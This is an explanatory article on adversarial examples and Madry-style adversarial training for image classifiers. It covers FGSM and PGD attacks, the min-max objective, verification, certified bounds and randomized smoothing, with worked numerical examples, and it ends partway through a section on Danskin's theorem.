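# Madry-style adversarial training, and how closely in-context methods match it

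## Adversarial examples, the min-max objective and in-context learning

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm looks for the small change to each input that most harms the model's performance, and the model then learns from the altered input instead of the original. The term now usually refers to the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT. This method changes a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and a developer has to run it again for each new task. Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Whether a model that adapts this way can be just as robust is a newer and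 harder question.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, noise-like pattern in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the image, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The two photographs look the same to a person. The pattern changed each pixel value by only 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

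An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. Write the change as a vector δ, with one entry for each number in the input, and measure its size with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

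The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm a perturbation may have, and it can be interpreted only if the norm and the pixel scale are given. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the attacker may shift every number by up to 8, which gives an ℓ2 length of at most about 443. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 443 could instead move three of the numbers from one end of the scale to the other and leave the rest unchanged.

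Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small matter with an argument that is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε shifts the score most by moving every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget per pixel stays fixed as the image grows, but the shift grows with $n$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours (150,528 numbers), with weights of size 0.01 and the panda example's ε of 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.03.

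Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. They used it to produce the panda picture.

Experiments also show that a model can cope well with random noise and have no defence against an adversary. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, but networks still classified 51% correctly. Their adversarial digits had roughly a sixteenth of that distortion, and the targeted networks misclassified every one. Theorists are still studying how widespread this weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

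The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and may have to train a stand-in model and hope that examples that fool it also fool the target. They often do, but the rate varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested six small digit classifiers against one another, examples made for one model fooled another 2% to 87% of the time. Robustness to white-box attack is the stronger claim because it does not depend on keeping the weights secret.

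Papers in this literature commonly report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on both the attack and the budget. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, one adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM but 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step and keeps the result within the budget. An attack can miss damaging perturbations that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

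### The min-max objective

Ordinary training tries to make a model's average loss small. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the labelled examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, so in practice the average is over a training set.

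Nothing in that formula concerns inputs near $x$. A model can reach a very low average loss and still fail a hair's breadth away from every training image. The adversarial objective repairs this by putting an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The label stays $y$ because we assume that no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ is large enough to change the input's true class.

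The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights θ fixed and finds the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that make this highest loss as small as possible on average. Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of θ and a new choice of δ for every example. The objective therefore assumes a white-box attacker that is close to the worst case the perturbation budget allows.

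For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the label be $y = +1$ or $-1$, let the model's score be $w^\top x + b$, and let the loss be $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$. The worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ budget lowers $y(w^\top x+b)$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The whole objective collapses to

$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)}\big)\Big].$$

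To be safe, an example now has to fall on the right side of the boundary by more than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Ordinary training does not provide this margin. Goodfellow and colleagues ordinarily trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, its error rate was 99%. Deep networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, so adversarial training relies on a search that may miss it.

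A value near zero would mean that few inputs have a perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ that fools the model. When the model picks the wrong label, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the objective's value were 0.01, at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of inputs could have such a perturbation. This bound would hold against every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, which distinguishes the formulation from a defence against a particular known attack.

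The bound covers only $\mathcal{S}$, so a model with a tiny loss under an ℓ∞ budget may still fail on a rotated image. The bound also requires the true maximum, but a search such as PGD returns only the worst perturbation it found. A small loss on those perturbations is therefore good evidence of robustness but not a proof. In any case, a network with 45.8% robust accuracy has an objective value far from zero.

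### Where the objective came from

MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* traces minimax decision rules in statistics, which prepare for the worst case, to a paper Wald published in 1939. In the mature theory, set out in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), a minimax solution is the decision rule that minimizes the largest risk over all the probability distributions that might be the true one. Wald thought this a reasonable choice when the statistician has no prior probabilities to average with, and he showed that the problem can be read as a zero-sum game between two players. MacTutor also records some disagreement over how much he owed here to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's maximum is over possible distributions, whereas adversarial training keeps the distribution fixed and takes the maximum over changes to each input.

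Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, is closer to the modern setting. It deals with problems whose data may contain errors, confines those errors to an "uncertainty set", and looks for the solution with the best worst case. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, point out that some familiar statistical methods turn out to be robust optimisation in disguise. Take a regression that fits coefficients $x$ so that $Ax$ comes close to $b$, and let an adversary corrupt the data matrix $A$ by any Δ of total size γ:

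$$\min_x \max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\gamma}\|(A+\Delta)x-b\|_2 \;=\; \min_x\; \|Ax-b\|_2+\gamma\|x\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a version of ridge regression, and it contains no adversary. Here, defending against the worst case is equivalent to preferring simple models, which may be why early work on adversarial training often treated it as a way to improve ordinary accuracy.

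Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. They used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network output a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They also tried mixing such examples back into training. This brought a small network's error on unmodified handwritten digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. The search was slow, which made larger experiments hard.

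FGSM removed that obstacle in 2014 because it needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they regenerated as the model changed. On handwritten digits, error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control experiment, training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, so the gain came from choosing the perturbation adversarially rather than from simply altering the images. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the procedure amounts to minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, but they did not build the method around that interpretation.

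Two 2015 papers wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues proposed choosing the network that minimises the summed worst-case loss, with a norm bound on each perturbation, and dropped the clean-example term from Goodfellow's mixed objective. Shaham and colleagues reached practically the same formula from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training point. Both groups considered the inner maximum too hard to compute for a deep network, so they maximised a linear approximation of the loss instead. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this gives FGSM or something very like it.

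The min-max formula had already been published when Mądry and colleagues adopted it, and they trace it to Wald. Their main addition was evidence that the inner maximization problem is more tractable than it looks. When they ran PGD from many random starting points, it reached many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a decent search will usually come close to the highest loss that gradient-based methods can find. They then trained on multi-step PGD perturbations instead of one-step ones.

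They also tested against much stronger attacks and sharply criticized earlier testing. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can get 70% of these identical squares right, so the figure reflected a weak attack. I think this criticism matters as much as the training method itself, because training and testing both depend on how well the attack approximates the inner maximum.

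### In-context learning

Everything so far adapts a model to a task by changing θ. In-context learning leaves θ alone. Someone gives a language model a prompt such as this one:

> "Stopped working after two days." → negative
>
> "Exactly what I needed." → positive
>
> "The handle came off in my hand." → negative
>
> "Would happily buy it again." → ?

The model continues the text, and a capable one will write "positive". The three labelled lines are the demonstrations and the last line is the query. Swap in demonstrations that label sentences by topic, and the same model with the same weights will sort by topic instead. The method is not limited to text, either: the demonstrations can be vectors of numbers with numerical labels, a form that is convenient for mathematical analysis. In general the prediction has the form

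$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}}),$$

where the demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ do the job that a training set does elsewhere.

In in-context learning, an adversary can still search for a small δ to add to the query, as in the min-max objective, and can also attack the demonstrations. But there is no minimisation over θ when the model is given the task, so any robustness has to come from the context or from weights fixed earlier without knowledge of the task. The natural baseline is per-task adversarial training, which runs the full min-max procedure on the task at hand. The question is whether a model that adapts only through its context can be as robust as one adversarially trained for that task, against the same attacker with the same budget.

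## How the inner maximisation finds a damaging perturbation

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The exact solution for a linear classifier shows what a search on a network has to find. Keep the logistic loss and the labels of +1 and −1, leave out the constant $b$, and call $m = y\,w\cdot x$ the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker wants the smallest margin the budget allows. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by

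$$y\,w\cdot\delta=\sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i .$$

An ℓ∞ budget lets each $\delta_i$ range from −ε to ε whatever the other entries do, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of $y\,w_i\,\delta_i$ is $-\epsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving input $i$ the full distance against its weight. Putting the terms together gives the worst perturbation and the worst margin:

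$$\delta^\star=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad m^\star=y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

For $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(0.6,0.2,0.4)$ and $y=+1$, the margin is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, and $\|w\|_1$ is 3.5. With ε = 0.3, the worst perturbation is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3). It moves the input to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and reduces the margin to 0.15. The classifier is still right, but the probability it gives the correct label drops from 77% to 54%. With ε = 0.4, the margin is −0.2 and the predicted label flips. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1.2/3.5, or about 0.34.

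Random guessing is a poor way to find this perturbation. At ε = 0.4, only one of the eight ways to choose the three signs flips the label (the next best leaves a margin of 0.2). A 28-by-28 MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and therefore $2^{784}$ sign patterns.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is $-y\,w/(1+e^{m})$. Its sign is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the pattern just derived, so FGSM is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, do the same calculation for linear regression with squared error. There the worst perturbation pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, which also matches FGSM.

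### From one step to many

FGSM applies the same recipe to a neural network:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

A network's gradient changes from point to point, so FGSM is only an approximation. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full ε as if the gradient stayed the same. If the loss rises until a pixel has changed by 0.1 and then falls, FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves that pixel past the peak.

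FGSM's one-step shortcut hardly matters against an undefended network. In one MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained version scored 95.6% against FGSM, but only 89.3% against the strongest PGD attack they ran on it. The shortcut is a worse problem in training, where a network can learn to resist FGSM and remain defenceless against PGD.

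PGD takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget, with step size α and $T$ steps, it runs as follows:

```
δ ← random point, every entry between −ε and ε
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    s ← sign(g)
    δ ← δ + α·s
    δ ← δ with every entry clipped to [−ε, ε]
    δ ← δ with x + δ clipped to the valid pixel range
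return x + δ
```

The random start makes restarts worthwhile, since a run that always began at $x$ would follow the same path every time. The gradient costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Taking its sign makes every pixel with a nonzero gradient move by exactly α, so a sensible step size is easy to choose. The raw gradient can shrink almost to nothing when the model is confident: in the logistic example its size carries the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.23 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The step goes uphill on the loss, despite the word "descent" in the name, which refers to descent on the negative of the loss. Finally, the clipping is the projection. It returns any pixel that has left the permitted box to the nearest point inside. (For an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is too long.)

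On the three-input classifier, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, suppose the random start is δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.25), which happens to help the classifier and gives a margin of 1.825. Each step lowers the first and third entries by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. After six steps, with some clipping at the end, δ is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) and the margin is 0.15. PGD's extra steps are useful only when the loss surface is curved. This model is linear, so its slope never changes direction, and FGSM would have reached the same δ in one step.

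Haldar and Song also analyse an idealised version with infinitely small steps, which follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a pixel reaches its limit, the path drops that pixel's part of the gradient and continues along the face of the box. The loss never falls along this path, but the path may end at a saddle point (a flat spot that is not a peak) or at a peak that is only local. Real PGD takes finite steps, so it can also overshoot.

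### Choosing steps and restarts

The step size α and the number of steps $T$ have to be chosen together to suit the budget ε. If α times $T$ is less than ε, a pixel that starts in the middle of its allowed range cannot reach the edge. If α is close to ε, each PGD step can cross much of the box, making the search nearly as crude as FGSM.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, using seven steps of size 2. Four steps take a pixel from the centre of its permitted range to the edge, which leaves three for corrections. All seven cover 14 of the range's 16 units, so even a pixel with a bad random start can cross most of it. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so they can move only one way without leaving the scale, and 30 steps can take them across their whole permitted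 range.

They used a single random start for each image during training. The network sees every image many times, and each time PGD picks a fresh start, so the restarts happen anyway over the course of training. Testing is different, because an image should count as a failure if any run fools the network. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had these accuracies at ε = 0.3:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
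|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarting the attack on MNIST lowered accuracy more than adding steps did, but it took more computation. Twenty starts of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for a single 100-step run. On CIFAR10, going from 7 steps to the 20 used for testing lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and the paper reports that other settings made little further difference.

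### The shape of the loss surface

A network's loss is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values, and a local search could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from many uniformly random points in the permitted box around MNIST and CIFAR10 test images, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For a handful of images, they used 100,000 starts each and continued every run until the loss stopped rising.

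Two maxima from different runs were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angle between them was close to 90°. For CIFAR10 at ε = 8, two random points are about 362 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the maxima were not small variations of one perturbation. Yet the final losses for each image fell in a narrow band with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

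Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of maxima. It dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point, so the maxima appear to be distinct, with high loss between them. Some of the damaging perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Larger perturbations also aligned less well with that gradient, which helps explain why FGSM falls behind at larger budgets.

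In the table above, 20 restarts produced nearly 3% more failures even though these losses cluster, probably because accuracy depends on a threshold. When an image's worst loss is close to the point where the label changes, a small difference between two runs decides whether the attack succeeds.

### The first-order conjecture

From this evidence, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack (one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input) would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which promises security only against attackers with limited computing power. The restriction to first-order attacks seemed reasonable because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning is first-order. They accepted that isolated maxima with much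 higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports encouraging tests. When PGD used a different loss, based on the gap between the network's scores for the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label, CIFAR10 accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% under ordinary PGD. But this test still relied on PGD to search for perturbations. The 100,000 restarts have a similar weakness, since they show that PGD is consistent but not how high the loss gets in places PGD never reaches.

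A public contest provided a better test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited anyone to attack one of their adversarially trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, and later released its weights to allow white-box attacks. The network's accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 92.52% under one run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts. By August 2021, the best attack on the leaderboard had reduced it to 88.00%. After nearly four years of attempts by other people, the best attack caused 162 more errors than PGD with 50 restarts, fewer than the 290 that the restarts had added to a single run.

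The conjecture held up well as a rough guide to this network, but it is harder to defend as a guarantee. Square Attack, one of the entries that beat 50 restarts of PGD, reached 88.25% by random search without gradients. Another reached 88.13% using a form of PGD with better starting points.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) designed that second attack. Perturbations that are far apart in pixel space can affect the network's outputs in much the same way, so uniformly random starts may be less varied than they look. Their method picks starts that spread out the network's output scores, then runs an ordinary attack from them. Adding it to existing attacks lowered the accuracy of recently proposed defences by 1% to 17%. A 17% drop is a large error for anyone who had relied on uniform starts, though the figures cover various defences, not only networks trained with PGD. Later test suites such as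 AutoAttack combine several kinds of attack partly for this reason.

### Perturbations that PGD misses

Even if the conjecture were exactly true, it would cover only first-order attackers. PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so a network that PGD fails to fool may still have adversarial examples in the box.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of PGD missing a damaging perturbation. They attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1, with 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. The network still classified the worst point found as an 8, but an exhaustive search of the allowed perturbations found one that made the network classify the image as a 2.

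Measuring how often this happens requires an exact method, which exists for small networks. Most of these networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the search for an attack can be written as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit whose input could be positive or negative within the perturbation budget. A solver works through these possibilities until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

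Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran such a solver on MNIST networks. For a small adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03% of images, while the true figure was 9.74%. The gap was wider at larger budgets. For a network trained with a certified method at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of images, while the true figure was 48.98%, so it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

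These misses don't refute the first-order conjecture, since the solver is not a first-order attack. They show that a network's accuracy against PGD can be well above its accuracy against all perturbations in the box. The first result is more relevant to Madry-style training, and there the gap was under one percentage point, on a network of only 400 hidden units.

Exact checking quickly becomes computationally demanding, and adversarially trained networks are particularly hard to check. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture of about 4,800 ReLUs. Checking the one trained with a certified method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, while checking the adversarially trained one took 136 seconds. For 3% of the test images, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on the adversarially trained network without an answer. That network had more than four times as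 many ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative within the perturbation budget.

### Certified bounds and their price

Certification methods prove a limit on how much damage any allowed perturbation can do. This lets them avoid both searching for a damaging perturbation and calculating the worst case exactly.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method to follow, starts with the box of permitted inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $W\mu+b$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with the minus signs removed. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no perturbation in the box can make the network misclassify the input.

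For the three-input classifier at ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic gives a score between 0.15 and 2.25, and the lower end is the exact worst case. With more layers, the range can be too wide, because the method does not track that different units depend on the same inputs. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6.

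Better bounds help only to a limited extent. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a family of more careful methods, based on linear programming, on ten MNIST images. For both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the smallest budget at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the largest budget those methods could certify, and the true limit lies between the two.

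A developer can close much of this gap by training the network to have tight bounds, but this makes it less accurate. Training with interval bounds can be faster than PGD training. On a small MNIST network in 2018, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds for each pass through the training data with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. But on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, their interval-trained network misclassified 84.04% of the unmodified images, compared with 51.52% for a PGD-trained network of the same design. With ε at 1 on the 0–255 scale, the interval-trained network had a proven accuracy of 6.13%. The PGD-trained network scored 29.97% against PGD, without a proof that it would do as well against other perturbations. Researchers have since looked for a compromise. *Certified Training* (2022) describes a method that computes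 interval bounds on a smaller box inside the permitted one. The result is often not a true bound, but on a small MNIST network it was closer to the exact worst-case loss than either PGD or full interval bounds.

Randomised smoothing certifies a different kind of classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label with probability $p$ above one half, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

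$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius $R$ is 0.64.

In the proof, the easiest network to fool among those with the same $p$ is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the perturbation. Even that network keeps its majority until the perturbation reaches length $R$. For the three-input classifier, which is linear, the formula gives exactly the ℓ2 distance from the input to the boundary, 1.2/2.29 or about 0.52, for any σ. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's internals, so it works for networks far too large for exact solvers.

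Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. On 2019 hardware, each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR10 image and 110 seconds for a full-size ImageNet image. The noise also reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, they could certify 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (on a 0–1 pixel scale), using a classifier that got 67% right without an attack. At a radius of 3, they could certify 12%, using a classifier that got 44% right without an attack.

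The ℓ2 guarantee is also hard to extend to the ℓ∞ budgets common in adversarial training. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 12. With 100,000 samples and the 0.1% error rate, the method can certify a radius of at most about 4σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Covering the whole ℓ∞ box would therefore require noise with σ of about 3, three times the level Cohen and colleagues used for their largest reported radius.

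Sampling remains the main practical burden of randomized smoothing. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies prediction and certification time as the method's main weakness, and proposes choosing the number of samples separately for each image. Experiments in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still used 10,000 samples per certificate and covered only 500 ImageNet images. By contrast, the CIFAR10 training attack of Mądry and colleagues needs seven gradients per image, few enough to rerun the attack each time that image is used in training.

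## How the outer minimisation trains on those perturbations

### The training loop

Adversarial training puts the PGD attack inside an otherwise ordinary training loop. Ordinary training draws a small batch of examples at random, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way against that gradient. The adversarial version perturbs the batch first:

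```
θ ← random initial weights
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of K labelled examples (x₁, y₁), ..., (x_K, y_K)
    for each example i in the batch:
        δᵢ ← PGD perturbation of xᵢ at the current θ
    hold δ₁, ..., δ_K fixed
    G ← average over i of the gradient of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η·G
```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The loop differentiates the same loss with respect to the input during the attack and with respect to the weights in the update. Mądry and colleagues left out the unmodified images that Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed in. The attack has to run again each time an image comes up, because a perturbation that fooled the network in the last pass through the data may not fool it with its current weights.

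For example, at ε = 0.3 the attack on the three-input classifier, whose weights are (2, −1, 0.5), moves the input from (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and lowers the margin to 0.15. With a learning rate of 1, one update adds 0.46 times the perturbed input to the weights, making them about (2.14, −0.77, 0.55). This raises the worst-case margin to 0.31. It also reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how much an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin, from 3.5 to 3.45. An ordinary update from the same starting weights, using the original input, raises the worst-case margin only to 0.22 and increases the sum to 3.69.

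The weights take only one small step before the attacker responds, because the two sides can cycle forever if each plays its full best reply. In a toy game, the defender picks θ between −1 and 1 to make θδ small, and the attacker picks δ in the same range to make it large. The defender's safe choice is θ = 0. If the defender starts at θ = 1, the attacker answers δ = 1, the defender moves to θ = −1, the attacker switches to δ = −1, and the cycle repeats. With small steps of size η, the defender ends up staying within η of zero. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier on a simple statistical model, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust.

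### Why the perturbations can stay fixed

Holding the perturbations fixed looks like cheating, since the worst perturbation depends on the weights. For a single example, write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ and let

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}g(\theta,\delta)$$

be the adversarial loss that training has to reduce. A small change to θ affects φ in two ways: it changes the loss at the old worst perturbation, and it shifts the location of the worst perturbation. The loop ignores the second effect.

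The shift in the perturbation adds nothing to the slope of φ, because the old perturbation was already a maximum. If that maximum is inside the budget and the loss is smooth, the loss is almost flat around it, so a small shift gains the attacker almost nothing. If the maximum is on the edge of the budget, the loss may still be rising outwards, but the attacker cannot move that way without exceeding the budget.

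The linear classifier confirms this exactly. Its worst-case margin is $y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which already accounts for the attacker's response to every change in the weights. The derivative with respect to a nonzero weight $w_i$ is $y\,x_i-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Holding the perturbation fixed at $\delta^\star_i=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ and differentiating the ordinary margin $y\,w\cdot(x+\delta^\star)$ gives $y(x_i+\delta^\star_i)$, which is the same number.

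Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, makes the argument general. It requires that $\mathcal{S}$ be compact (closed and bounded, as a box of pixel changes is), that $g$ be continuous, and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to θ exist everywhere and vary continuously with both θ and δ. Let $\mathcal{S}^\star(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. Then the slope of φ in any direction $h$ is

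$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^\star(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta).$$

If only one perturbation $\delta^\star$ reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient at $\theta$, equal to $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^\star)$, which is the gradient the loop computes. This avoids the considerable extra computation of tracking how the whole attack changes with every weight in the network at each update.

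### Where the theorem's conditions fail

Deep networks break the conditions in three places, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two of them in 2017.

The first is smoothness. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss doesn't have a gradient at every θ. Mądry and colleagues replied that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. A more general version of the theorem also covers functions with kinks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that this version still gives a usable direction, as long as the attack has found a perturbation that attains the true maximum.

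The second problem is that PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. If it stops at the wrong point, the update can even be zero. Suppose $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta$, with δ between −1 and 1, and the current θ is 1. The worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a slope of 1 in θ. An attack that wrongly stopped at δ = 0 would give a slope of 0, and θ would not change.

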